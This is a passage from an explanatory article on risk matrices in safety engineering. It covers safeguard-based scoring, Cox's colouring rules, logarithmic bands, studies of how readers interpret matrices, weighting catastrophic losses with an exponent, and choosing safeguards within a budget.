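Gregorian and Yoo turned Leveson's idea into a full matrix in their 2021 MIT thesis, which she supervised. They score the safeguards against each scenario, giving 3 points for a design change that makes the cause less frequent, 2 for detecting the cause and responding to it, and 1 for training and procedures. Each kind of safeguard counts only once, so two design changes still score 3. The total replaces the probability rating, and each range of totals corresponds to a probability level in MIL-STD-882E.

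| Total score | Safeguards | Equivalent probability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Frequent |
| 1 | Training only | Probable |
| 2 to 3 | Detection, with or without training, or a design change alone | Occasional |
| 4 to 5 | A design change with either training or detection | Remote |
| 6 | All three | Improbable |

A scenario that the safeguards remove completely counts as eliminated. For each remaining scenario, the analyst also judges how severe the accident would be with each safeguard in place, using the standard's numbers from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible). The severity rating is the average of these numbers, rounded down to the worse category. For example, ratings of 4, 3 and 3 average 3.33, which rounds down to 3 (marginal).

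Both calculations do arithmetic on ordinal scales, and the average can produce strange results. Gregorian and Yoo describe two design changes to a mountain path where hikers could fall off a cliff. A guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, so the severity rating stays at 1. A safety net makes a fall harmless, so the severity rating changes to 4.

- Net alone: the safeguard score is 3 and the severity is 4. With the classes of MIL-STD-882E, an occasional, negligible hazard is LOW.
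- Net and rail: the safeguard score is still 3, but the severity is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. An occasional, critical hazard is SERIOUS.

Adding the guard rail makes the path safer but raises its rating by two classes. Using the least severe rating that any working safeguard achieves would avoid this, but it would understate the severity if that safeguard might fail.

The safeguard score can produce the same rating that Leveson objected to in the Black Hawk assessment. A display system with redundant hardware, a failure warning and trained pilots has all three kinds of safeguard, so it scores 6, which is equivalent to improbable. Scoring each scenario separately helps somewhat, because redundant hardware should earn no points against a flaw in the software requirements, but it works only if someone has thought of the flaw.

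Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that a scale such as 1, 5 and 15 might be more accurate than evenly spaced scores. They kept 1, 2 and 3 because those scores were easier to use and nobody had measured how much better one kind of safeguard is than another. They also expect some people to manipulate the scores, and recommend that the people who propose and score the safeguards not rate the severity as well.

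The thesis tests the matrix on a future military helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. It tries one version that rates each scenario separately and another that groups scenarios under broader hazards. The helicopter was hypothetical, so there were no accidents or test results to compare with the ratings. The trial shows that analysts can use the method on a complex design, but it cannot show whether the method ranks risks better than an ordinary matrix does. The ratings also assume that the programme adopts every recommended safeguard, which the thesis describes as unlikely.

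### Whether explicit probabilities do better

Leveson is also sceptical of calculating probabilities more carefully to solve these problems. She writes that the few evaluations of probabilistic risk analysis, the standard quantitative method, all had poor results. She cites a 2002 report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory on risk analyses of chemical plants and her own 1995 book. She knows of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy, so these poor results don't show that the matrix is any better.

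Smith reports that a study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense advised against making quantitative analysis compulsory, because it could lead to wrong conclusions and a "false sense of certainty". Smith still recommends quantitative analysis for hazards with severe consequences and for systems with a numerical safety requirement, such as fuzes and nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense calls suitable numerical data "generally preferable" where they exist.

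The best argument for explicit numbers is that other people can check them. Two of Smith's own examples show how:

- A part fails on average once in 100,000 hours and is in use for 2,000. The probability of failure is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 0.0198. Smith labels this remote, but by the standard's limits it is probable. For a catastrophic hazard, the correction raises the rating from SERIOUS to HIGH.
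- A simulation produces 125 failures in 500,000 runs, a rate of 0.00025. Separately, 577 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.0052 at 95 percent confidence. Smith multiplies the two to get 0.0000013. This is reasonable only if the accident requires two independent failures. If the simulation and the trials measured the same failure, the simulated rate of 0.00025 would stand, and the published figure would be almost 200 times too low.

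If Smith had given only the word "remote", nobody could have found either problem. A reviewer can check a fault tree in a similar way, by looking for a single fault that would cause the accident on its own or a shared cause that would defeat two safeguards at once. Two fires were enough to show that Boeing's battery estimate was badly wrong, because the estimate was a number.

However, a reviewer can check only the causes the analyst included. A fault tree for the Black Hawk's displays that covered only hardware would have had the same gap as the official assessment, even though its answer would have been more precise. STPA could help a quantitative analysis by supplying scenarios that belong in the tree even when nobody can give them a reliable probability.

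Very small probabilities are also hard to confirm by testing. It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is below one in a million. Smith's 577 trials could support no better rating than "occasional", two levels above "improbable".

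## Redesigned matrices: colouring rules and logarithmic scales

The matrix gave the wrong order for the fuel leaks, the oil leaks and the drilling outcomes even though the ratings were right, so better probability estimates would not have helped. To repair the matrix itself, Cox proposed rules for colouring the cells, and Levine and others replaced evenly spaced bands with bands that rise by powers of ten. Some critics consider both repairs pointless, because anyone with the numbers to build a sound matrix could rank the hazards without one.

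### Three requirements for the colours

The colouring rules apply to matrices with green, yellow and red cells. In the drawing below, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into three equal bands.

```
frequency
2/3 to 1       G   Y   R
1/3 to 2/3     G   Y   Y
0 to 1/3       G   G   G
               low to high severity
```

This matrix meets all three of Cox's requirements, which Eight to Late explains in detail:

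- **Weak consistency.** Every red hazard must have a larger expected loss than every green one. Here red starts at 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 and green stops at 1/3 × 1 = 0.33.
- **Betweenness.** A small rise in frequency and severity must not turn a green hazard red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to cross a cell of another colour. If the centre cell were green, a hazard at 0.66 on both scales would turn red at 0.67.
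- **Consistent colouring.** Hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so the rule applies only to red and green. A cell that lies entirely above the green range is red, and one that lies entirely below the red range is green. Yellow is for cells that overlap both ranges or separate red from green.

The third requirement stops a designer from avoiding errors by making nearly every cell yellow.

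### Two lemmas and the colourings that survive

Under weak consistency, no red cell may share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.4 to 0.6, the red cell beside it covers 0.6 to 0.8, and both cover frequencies from 0.6 to 0.8. A line of equal risk through the middle of their shared edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. For example, a green hazard with a severity of 0.59 and a frequency of 0.79 has an expected loss of 0.47, while a red one at 0.61 on both scales has an expected loss of only 0.37. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because with only two, a red cell would have to share an edge with a green one somewhere.

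Under the second lemma, no red cell may lie in the lowest row or column. The lowest frequency band starts at zero, so every cell in it contains hazards with almost no expected loss, however severe they are. If the bottom right cell were red, it would include a hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.01, whose expected loss of 0.009 is lower than the 0.0225 of a green hazard at 0.15 on both scales.

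A matrix that meets all three requirements must be green throughout its lowest row and column and have no red in its second row or column. Eight to Late concludes that only one colouring is possible for a 3×3 matrix (the one above) and only one for a 4×4. Krisper gives two for a 5×5.

```
4×4            5×5, more red       5×5, less red

G Y R R        G Y R R R           G G Y R R
G Y R R        G Y R R R           G G Y Y R
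G Y Y Y        G Y Y R R           G G G Y Y
G G G G        G G Y Y Y           G G G G G
               G G G G G           G G G G G
```

A few other colourings also meet the requirements. One is a 4×4 matrix with one red cell in the top right corner, yellow in the three cells around it and green everywhere else. Its red starts at 0.5625 and its green stops at 0.5. The argument for a single 4×4 colouring depends on the assumption that only the lowest row and column are green, which excludes this matrix.

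The colours still determine the order of only a minority of pairs of hazards. In *Risk matrices*, Pickering and Cowley repeat a calculation by Cox for a 5×5 matrix with three red cells and 17 green ones, as in the last drawing. They give the chance of correctly ordering two random hazards as 3/25 × 17/25, or 8.2 percent. This counts only the pairs in which the red hazard comes first, and counting both orders doubles the figure to 16.3 percent. The same calculation, with both orders counted, gives 25.6 percent for the other 5×5 matrix, 21.9 percent for the 4×4 and 12.3 percent for the 3×3.

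The rules do protect the 3×3 and 4×4 matrices drawn here from misordering hazards on the kind of falling line that made Cox's two-by-two matrix worse than chance. In both matrices, the colour depends only on the lower of a hazard's two ranks. Frequency and severity have a fixed sum on such a line, so expected loss rises with the smaller of the two. A hazard therefore never gets a higher-risk colour than another on the same line with a greater expected loss.

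The 5×5 matrix with more red has no such protection. A hazard at 0.35 on both scales is green, with an expected loss of 0.1225. A hazard with a severity of 0.25 and a frequency of 0.45 has the same sum, 0.7, but is yellow despite its lower expected loss of 0.1125.

### What equal linear bands cost

A green bottom row makes sense for some hazards. Pickering and Cowley give the example of being struck by a meteorite, which would be catastrophic but is so unlikely that nobody needs to prevent it. In many matrices it nevertheless rates above low and so requires some preventive action.

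But the lowest of four equal bands is very wide. If the depot used the 4×4 matrix, with frequencies from 0 to 100 a year and losses from $0 to $10 million, the lowest bands would end at 25 occurrences a year and $2.5 million. The collisions, the fire, the building collapse and the tool breakages would all be green, as would a $9 million accident that happened 20 times a year.

The matrix would contain no inversions among the depot's hazards, but it would not help anyone choose between them. Cox's rules limit errors between colours but allow almost unlimited ties within green. Most real hazards happen far less often than the most frequent one on the list, so most end up tied in green.

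### A military matrix that passes the lemmas and fails the test

The two lemmas can be checked without arithmetic, but checking them alone is not enough, as the authority matrix of MIL-STD-882C shows. In the drawing below, H, M and L stand for HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW.

```
              negligible   marginal   critical   catastrophic
frequent          M           H          H            H
probable          L           M          H            H
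occasional        L           M          H            H
remote            L           L          M            H
improbable        L           L          L            M
```

No HIGH cell shares an edge with a LOW one, and the lowest row and column contain no HIGH cells. The matrix therefore passes both lemmas, but it fails weak consistency. It did so earlier with the money limits of the 2000 edition, and it does so again with those of 2012, which put the borders between severity categories at $100,000, $1 million and $10 million:

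- Remote, catastrophic: 0.000002 × $20 million = $40. The rating is HIGH.
- Probable, negligible: 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500. The rating is LOW.

The LOW hazard has more than 60 times the expected loss of the HIGH one. The lemmas do not exclude this inversion because they apply only to neighbouring cells and the edges of the matrix, whereas weak consistency applies to every pair of HIGH and LOW cells. The next table pairs three HIGH cells with the LOW cells that touch them at a corner.

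| HIGH cell | Lowest expected loss | LOW cell at its corner | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, catastrophic | $10 | Improbable, critical | $10 |
| Occasional, critical | $1,000 | Remote, marginal | $1,000 |
| Frequent, marginal | $10,000 | Probable, negligible | $10,000 |

Conflicts occur only between rows, where a remote, catastrophic hazard can have an expected loss as low as $10, while a probable, negligible one can reach almost $10,000.

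These corners also break the betweenness rule. A $990,000 loss with a probability of 0.00099 is LOW. If both figures rise by about 2 percent, to $1.01 million and 0.00101, the hazard becomes HIGH without being MEDIUM in between.

### Bands that rise by powers of ten

In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, a presentation to chemical engineers, Baybutt (2015) rejects the assumption that each cell of a matrix covers a separate range of risk. He identifies linear axes as the problem and proposes logarithmic ones. Levine similarly proposes logarithmic matrices, arguing that they are better for distinguishing hazards whose risks differ enormously.

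The size of the possible errors follows from the band limits. Number the bands so that frequency band *f* runs from 10^(f−1) to 10^f, and severity band *s* runs from 10^(s−1) to 10^s. The expected losses in a cell then have these limits:

- Lowest: 10^(f−1) × 10^(s−1) = 10^(f+s−2)
- Highest: 10^f × 10^s = 10^(f+s)

Both limits depend only on the sum of the two ranks, so all cells on one diagonal cover the same range. Each range spans a factor of 100.

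| Sum of ranks | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 7 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 8 | $1 million | $100 million |

If the matrix ranks hazards by this sum, it can put two hazards one diagonal apart in the wrong order, but only if their expected losses differ by less than a factor of ten. For example, a hazard with a sum of 7 can have an expected loss of $100,000, while one with a sum of 6 can have almost $1 million. This cannot happen to hazards two diagonals apart, because the range of expected losses for a sum of 8 starts where the range for 6 ends.

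Inversions between neighbouring diagonals should also be uncommon. If hazards are evenly distributed within their cells on the logarithmic scales, only one pair in 24 is in the wrong order.

Narrower bands reduce the error further. If each band covers a factor of three, the worst inversion is threefold, but a scale covering a factor of a million needs 13 bands instead of six. Assessors would also have to estimate each quantity to within a factor of three.

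The guarantee requires the same factor on both scales. Suppose frequency bands rise by a factor of five and severity bands by ten. A hazard with a frequency rank of 5 and a severity rank of 1 can have an expected loss of 625, while one with ranks of 1 and 3 can have an expected loss of almost 5,000. The first hazard is ranked higher because its ranks sum to 6 and the second's sum to 4, so even hazards two diagonals apart can be ranked in the wrong order when one expected loss is almost eight times the other.

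### Colouring a logarithmic matrix

Cox's first lemma still holds on logarithmic scales, because cells that share an edge are one diagonal apart and their risk ranges overlap. Weak consistency therefore requires at least one diagonal of another colour between green and red. Betweenness requires two such diagonals, because moving up diagonally across a corner raises the sum of the ranks by two.

The second lemma no longer holds if the lowest band starts above zero. One of Baybutt's sample matrices has severity levels from 1 to 1,000 deaths and frequency levels up to 1 in 100 a year. Each cell shows how much the company must reduce the risk, as a power of ten. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths both require a thousandfold reduction.

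Suppose the company coloured a cell red if it required at least a thousandfold reduction and green if it required none. One red cell would be in the lowest severity column. This is not a problem here, because an accident in that column kills one person, so its severity cannot be close to zero.

A second sample matrix covers harm to one person and has four severity levels: first aid, lost working time, hospital treatment and death. A first-aid case expected up to 0.5 times a year needs the same tenfold reduction as a death expected up to 0.0005 times a year, so the matrix equates one death with 1,000 first-aid cases. The tenfold limit on inversions depends on these steps between categories. If a company considers a death a million times as bad as a first-aid case, the limit no longer holds for its own ranking.

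Two changes would also make the authority matrix weakly consistent. Narrowing the remote band to one power of ten, from 0.0001 to 0.001, would raise the lowest expected loss of a remote catastrophe from $10 to $1,000. Changing the probable, negligible cell from LOW to MEDIUM would then lower the highest expected loss in any LOW cell to $1,000.

In 2012, the Department of Defense instead kept the wide remote band but rated a remote catastrophe SERIOUS and a probable, negligible hazard MEDIUM. This removed both cells from the comparison between the top and bottom classes, but hazards in the middle classes can still be badly out of order.

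### Open-ended bands

The tenfold limit requires every band to have an upper and a lower bound. In the Def Stan table, with the bands assumed for the depot, a class A hazard always has at least as large an expected loss as a class C one, but only because the catastrophic band stops at $10 million. Without that upper bound, a $5 billion accident with a yearly probability of 0.0005 would be rated incredible and catastrophic, which would put it in class C. Its expected loss would be $2.5 million a year, 25 times that of the smallest class A hazard.

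The repaired authority matrix has the same weakness. A catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance would be classed as improbable and therefore rated MEDIUM, whether it cost $10 million or $10 billion.

A designer can add a category beyond the worst loss anyone expects. Krisper suggests an extra extreme category for another reason: people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. But no scale can include every possible loss, and logarithmic bands never reach zero. It may be safest to remove any hazard beyond the last limit from the matrix and calculate its expected loss separately.

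### How people read the redesigned matrices

Even a well-designed matrix can mislead people who misread its scales, and logarithmic scales are hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 percent correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56 percent did when both scales were logarithmic.

In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to see flood risks described in one of three matrices or in a short paragraph. Participants then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more.

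| Description | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix with rectangular cells | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with cells that grow towards the top right | 7.75 |
| Paragraph of text | 7.21 |

Only the group given the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the group given the text, by about half a question. People in every group could look up single facts, averaging more than 6 out of 8 on simple questions such as how likely a risk was. They had trouble comparing risks on scales where each level was five times the last.

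The second experiment showed the benefit of labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. It also varied the format and the position of the key, and its 12 groups covered every combination.

| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, key built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
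| 1 to 625, key built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels affected scores much more than the format did. People who read a paragraph with the larger numbers scored 10.91, well above any group shown a matrix labelled 1 to 5. The benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, so it did not come only from reading a ratio off the axis.

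These results come from the general public. In the first experiment, the format made no difference among people with previous experience of matrices, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect.

Colour may cause a separate problem. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group behind these experiments, summarises further studies in which coloured cells biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

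This bias could waste money even in a matrix that meets all of Cox's requirements. Suppose yellow starts at an expected loss of $10,000. One safeguard reduces a risk from $11,000 to $9,000 and turns it green. Another, at the same price, reduces a risk from $90,000 to $20,000 and leaves it yellow. Someone who wants to see the colour change would choose the first, even though the second reduces the expected loss by 35 times as much.

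Other designers have tried to show uncertainty. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graph on which they could mark a range for each scale. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability, so the choice of format affects the ratings. The study could not determine which ratings were more accurate because the scenarios had no known frequencies to compare them with.

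### Repair or abolition

Krisper argues for avoiding risk matrices altogether. Pickering and Cowley argue against repairing them because if the values of likelihood and consequence are known, so is the risk, and nobody needs a matrix to rank the hazards. Checking a matrix for weak consistency requires numerical limits for every band. An organisation that can place its hazards within those limits has rough numbers for frequency and loss, and can multiply them.

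Krisper would also keep the uncertainty that categories discard. In the method he recommends, which draws on the books of Douglas Hubbard, a critic of qualitative risk scoring, the analyst works in three steps:

1. Estimate a plausible range for each quantity instead of a category.
2. Draw values at random from those ranges many times and calculate the loss each time.
3. Plot the chance of exceeding each amount of loss, and compare the curve with what the organisation is willing to tolerate.

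Even without the simulation, ranges contain more information than categories. Suppose the depot's manager thinks a major fire happens once in 50 to 200 years and costs $4 million to $12 million. The expected loss is then between $20,000 and $240,000 a year. If collisions cost between $12,000 and $25,000 a year, the fire is very probably the greater risk, although the ranges overlap slightly. In a matrix, the manager would have to rate the fire's likelihood as either remote or improbable, and that choice would determine whether the fire tied with the collisions or ranked below them.

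Defenders of the matrix reply that most organisations do not have such numbers. Pickering and Cowley, although critical of matrices, accept that establishing exact values is usually impractical because it takes more time and money than a project has. Julian Talbot adds that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and promotes discussion, which can be more useful than the rating. Baybutt calls the result "only an approximate estimate of risk" and suggests more quantitative methods for decisions that merit them.

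A lack of data is a weaker reason to use a logarithmic matrix than to use one with verbal categories, because an assessor who puts a hazard in the band from $1 million to $10 million has already made a numerical estimate. Adding the ranks amounts to multiplying rounded numbers, so the practical question is how much harm the rounding does.

With power-of-ten bands on both scales, rounding typically changes the expected loss by a factor of about 2.6. If rounding errors are independent of errors in the original estimates, rounding increases a typical total error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 12, or from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.2. A matrix therefore adds little error when estimates are very poor, as they may be for a new aircraft, but it wastes good information about collisions and tool breakages, which the depot can count.

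A group can discuss ranges as easily as categories, so discussion is not an argument for the matrix in particular. Krisper also cites Hubbard's warning that talking about risks can give people a sense of achievement without improving their decisions. Hubbard proposes measuring how well a method performs. Krisper concedes that this is difficult for quantitative methods too, because years may pass between an assessment and an accident.

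Weather forecasts can be checked soon after they are made. Taggart and Wilke designed a warning matrix with a scoring method that compares each forecast with what happened. In their example for Sydney, the forecaster estimates the chance of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in a day, and places each estimate in a probability band, with the bands divided at 10, 40 and 70 percent. Forecasters get the best expected score by choosing the bands that match their real estimates, so they can't improve it by changing a rating to get a convenient colour.

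Their matrix, like Cox's, gives the lowest rating to every cell in the bottom row and left column, but for a practical reason. The bottom row includes a probability of zero, and there is always some chance of severe weather, so a yellow cell in that row would mean a permanent warning. The scoring method would be much harder to use for rare accidents.

Pickering and Cowley suggest doing less rating of any kind. They describe guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that lets employers identify a hazard and go straight to deciding what to do about it. Swedish guidance from the 1980s similarly reserved detailed assessment for hazards with no obvious remedy. At the depot, a manager could fit a mirror at a blind corner without first ranking the collisions against the fire. The manager would still need to rank risks, with at least rough numbers, when expensive safeguards compete for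 the same budget.

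## Earthquake damage: whether expected loss is the right yardstick

In the earlier cases, a ranking counts as wrong if it disagrees with expected loss, but a manager might reasonably use another standard. A $9 million fire could close the depot, while $9 million of collisions spread over centuries would not. Wall, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that judging how serious a risk is requires knowing how much the decision maker minds each possible loss, as well as the probabilities and losses themselves.

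### Wall's earthquake example

In Wall's example, an official wants to know whether earthquake damage to infrastructure over the next 20 years is serious enough to need action. With enough data, analysts could simulate the cost of doing nothing:

1. Geologists supply the average number of earthquakes a year and their average strength. The model uses these to draw a random number of earthquakes and a random strength for each.
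2. Engineers and insurers supply a formula that converts strength into damage.
3. A spreadsheet runs the 20 years many times and records the total cost of each run.

The result is a distribution of costs, with about two thirds of them above 20 (Wall gives no currency or unit). This describes the uncertainty fully but does not show whether the risk is acceptable. For that, Wall adds a value function, in which the decision maker regards a cost of 20 as the dividing line between a gain and a loss:

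- Cost above 20: value = −5 × (cost − 20)^0.7
- Cost below 20: value = (20 − cost)^0.8

A cost of 10 has a value of 6.3, and a cost of 30 has a value of −25.1, so going over by 10 matters about four times as much as saving 10. The average value over the simulated costs is −8.431. Because this is negative, the decision maker considers the risk significant and looks for ways to reduce it.

The answer depends heavily on the dividing line, which Wall calls the reference point. If it were above 27.772, the average value would be positive, and the same person facing the same earthquakes would see no significant risk. The reference point could be something as arbitrary as last year's budget. The other parameters also vary between people, and Wall reports typical estimates of 2 to 5 for the multiplier and 0.5 to 0.8 for the exponents.

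Wall's function comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose. Explaining people's choices does not make it a good rule for spending public money on safety. Wall also writes that decision makers are risk averse, but under this function they would gamble with losses. A certain cost of 22 has a value of −8.1, while an even chance of 20 or 24 has an average value of −6.6. The decision maker would therefore take the gamble, although both options have the same average cost.

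The broader argument does not depend on this function. Wall considers colours and scores meaningless unless they reflect the decision maker's preferences. Multiplying ranks from 1 to 4, for instance, treats a catastrophic outcome as only a third more important than a serious one, but the decision maker may consider it five times as important.

### Giving catastrophes extra weight

If preferences matter, a matrix might depart from expected loss on purpose. An organisation that particularly fears disasters could want a rare, severe hazard to rank above a frequent, mild one that costs more on average. A simple way to test this defence is to raise each loss to a power, *a*, before multiplying:

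weighted loss = frequency × loss^*a*

When *a* is 1, this is expected loss. When *a* is 2, a loss ten times as large counts 100 times as much. When *a* is below 1, a loss ten times as large counts less than ten times as much, and when *a* is 0, only frequency matters.

If one hazard is more frequent and the other more severe, their weighted losses are equal when

*a* = log(ratio of frequencies) / log(ratio of losses)

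The small fuel leak happens 840 times as often as the weekly one, but the weekly one spills 160 times as much each time, so the two risks are equal when *a* is log 840 / log 160, or about 1.33. The car leaks 26 times as often as the aircraft, but the aircraft leaks 200 times as much each time, so their risks are equal when *a* is about 0.61. The table gives the same calculation for other inversions from earlier cases.

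| Ranked first | Ranked second | The order is right when *a* is |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly fuel leak | Hourly fuel leak | above 1.33 |
| Building collapse | Tool breakages | above 1.34 |
| Depot collisions | Depot fire | below 0.84 |
| Hazard S (small loss) | Hazard L (large loss) | below 0.83 |
| Severe drilling-fluid losses | Blowout | below 0.74 |
| Leaking car | Leaking aircraft | below 0.61 |

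If an organisation sets *a* at 1.4, a loss ten times as large counts 25 times as much. The top two rankings in the table then become correct, but the other four become more wrong. The aircraft's leak is 64 times as serious as the car's, up from 7.7 times, and the fire is 130 times as serious as the collisions, up from four. Giving catastrophes extra weight can justify a ranking that otherwise places the more severe hazard too high, but it makes the error worse when a matrix places that hazard too low.

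No single value of the exponent *a* can justify the Def Stan table's rankings, because the table produces both kinds of error at the same depot. Ranking the collisions above the fire is right only if *a* is below 0.84, and ranking the building collapse above the tool breakages is right only if *a* is above 1.34.

Wall's exponent for losses, 0.7, would justify the rankings of the collisions, hazard S and the drilling-fluid losses, but not those of the fuel leaks or the oil leaks. An exponent of 0.5, at the bottom of the range Wall reports, would also justify the ranking of the oil leaks. But a safety manager who defended the rankings this way would have to argue that a disaster deserves less weight than its cost.

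The defence is also weaker for the fuel leaks than the calculation suggests. Losing ten pounds of fuel is not a catastrophe, so a fear of disasters does not explain why anyone would give that loss extra weight.

A designer who wants to give catastrophes extra weight can do so explicitly. If every step on both scales is a factor of ten, adding the frequency rank to 1.4 times the severity rank orders risks by frequency times severity to the power of 1.4, apart from rounding. On such scales, the US Army's weights of 0.6 for consequence and 0.4 for likelihood would amount to an exponent of 1.5.

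Most matrices have no such rule, so a user cannot tell a deliberate preference from a mistake. Holt, Leach and colleagues, who work on pest risk assessment, treat matrices as utility functions, statements of what a decision maker values. They observe that designers usually fill in the cells one by one, so nobody can easily state a single principle behind the whole table. They propose using a small set of matrices built from simple rules instead.

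### Limits of the exponent

It can be hard to separate a preference from a measurement, as the blood transfusion data show. HIV and hepatitis G have the same expected loss in these data. At the study's frequencies, ten million transfusions would involve 10 cases of HIV and 100,000 of hepatitis G. Any exponent above 1 ranks HIV first. But someone who would prevent the ten HIV cases first may just believe that HIV is more than 10,000 times as bad as hepatitis G, the ratio used in the study. In that case, the severity values need correcting and expected loss can remain the standard.

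Dollar estimates can also leave out some losses. If a fire at the depot would also cause the loss of $20 million in contracts, its total cost is $29 million and its expected loss is $232,000 a year, not $72,000. The manager should include such losses before considering a higher exponent, or they may count the same concern twice.

An exponent other than one also makes the result depend on how the assessor groups events. Expected loss, which uses an exponent of one, is the same whether the assessor counts 840 spills of one ounce or one weekly loss of 840 ounces. If the assessor counts each leak's weekly total as one event, both leaks have one event a week, of 840 ounces for the small leak and 160 for the larger one. The small leak then ranks first for every exponent above zero, which removes the justification for ranking it second.

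Raising losses to a power also requires more information than averaging them. A fire that always costs $9 million has the same expected loss as one that is equally likely to cost $1 million or $17 million, but with an exponent of 2, the second fire counts 1.8 times as much. An assessor would therefore need the whole distribution of losses, as in Wall's simulation, which few users of a matrix have.

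Finally, a smooth curve may not match what the organisation fears. A company that can pay any bill up to $5 million but would fail above that cares a great deal about the difference between $4 million and $6 million, and perhaps very little about the difference between $20 million and $30 million. The exponent scales both steps by the same factor, because each is a 50 percent increase.

### Which uses an inversion would harm

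Most defenders of the matrix say that it is useful for other things, rather than claiming that its order reflects a carefully chosen value function. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt criticize the matrix's results but attribute part of its popularity to its apparent simplicity and transparency. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes and rejects a similar argument, that decision makers are more likely to use qualitative ranking in a crisis because it needs less data.

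Talbot considers the matrix one input alongside historical data, statistics and written threat assessments. He thinks it can be cost-effective when time or money is short, or when the risk is simple, as in manual handling. He also points out that in 2008 Cox called for using matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", not for abolishing them.

If a risk matrix is meant to prompt discussion, an inversion may do no harm. When people at a workshop discuss collisions and agree to fit a mirror, the discussion was useful whatever class the collisions are in. An inversion does harm when people use the classes to decide which risks not to discuss.

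The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift", to show which safety issues need more detailed analysis. An inversion hardly matters at this stage if both hazards go forward, because the analysis can correct their order. But if the cut-off for analysis falls between them, the larger risk may get no further attention.

At the depot, a sift that kept only classes A and B would make this mistake twice. It would keep the collisions and the building collapse, which together cost an average of $33,000 a year, and drop the fire and the tool breakages, which together cost $153,000. A sift that dropped only class D would keep all four, and under the assumed bands, no hazard it dropped could cost more than $1,000 a year. A generous cut-off therefore makes the sift much safer but requires more analysis.

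The Ministry also advises against relying on a matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues. An analyst following that advice would study the fire further, because it is catastrophic, but not the tool breakages, which are individually negligible.

An inversion does the most direct harm when managers address risks in ranked order. Suppose the depot can eliminate either the collisions or the fire risk this year and the other next year. If it starts with the collisions, which the matrix ranks higher, it leaves the $72,000 fire risk in place for a year, rather than the $18,000 collision risk. Following the matrix therefore costs the depot an extra $54,000 on average.

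Talbot writes from experience that treating the ten highest risks well typically deals with the next 20 adequately too, which suggests that the order of risks may matter less than it appears. That is plausible where many risks share a cause, since one fire-suppression system may protect a whole site. But he offers no data, and treating the top ten would not help with a large risk that shares no safeguard with them.

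### Ranking hazards and spending money

Talbot denies that the matrix is meant for dividing up a budget. He says that under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations analyse risks first and decide how to spend money in a later stage. Following this advice avoids a problem that even a perfect ranking would not solve.

Suppose one hazard costs 100 a year and another costs 60. One safeguard would cut the larger loss by 10 percent, and another at the same price would cut the smaller loss by 90 percent.

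- Larger hazard: 100 × 0.10 = 10 saved.
- Smaller hazard: 60 × 0.90 = 54 saved.

The hazards are ranked correctly, but a manager who starts with the top-ranked hazard saves less than a fifth of what the same money could save. The best use of the budget depends on how much each safeguard reduces the loss and what it costs.

Ranking the safeguards by their savings works in this example, but not for every problem. Suppose a mirror or a set of speed limiters would, on its own, halve the depot's collisions and save $9,000 a year, while better tools would save $7,000. All three cost the same, and the depot can afford two. Ranking by savings selects the mirror and the limiters. But once the mirror has halved the collisions, the limiters can save only another $4,500, for a total of $13,500 a year, whereas the mirror and the tools together would save $16,000.

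Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, describes a further difficulty, which arises when the benefits of safeguards are uncertain and correlated. Consider three safeguards at the same price, again with money for two:

- A and B rely on the same new sensor. If it works, which has a probability of 0.6, each saves $100,000. If it fails, neither saves anything.
- C uses different technology. It has a 0.55 chance of saving $100,000.

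On average, A and B save $60,000 each and C saves $55,000, so a list ranked by average saving puts A and B first. But A and B together have a 40 percent chance of saving nothing, compared with 18 percent (0.4 × 0.45) for A and C. The average saving from A and C is only slightly lower, at $115,000 instead of $120,000, so a cautious manager might well prefer that pair.

Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole combinations of safeguards, much as an investor chooses a set of shares that are unlikely to fall together. He writes that scoring systems in homeland security, environmental management and business do not account for such correlations, so their recommendations generally do not make the best use of the money.

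In this example, though, the list is wrong only for someone who dislikes uncertainty. The average saving from two safeguards that do not overlap is the sum of their separate average savings, whether or not those savings are correlated, so A and B are still the best choice by expected loss alone. Cox's argument about correlation, like Wall's about earthquakes, is therefore incomplete without a statement of how the decision maker values different outcomes.

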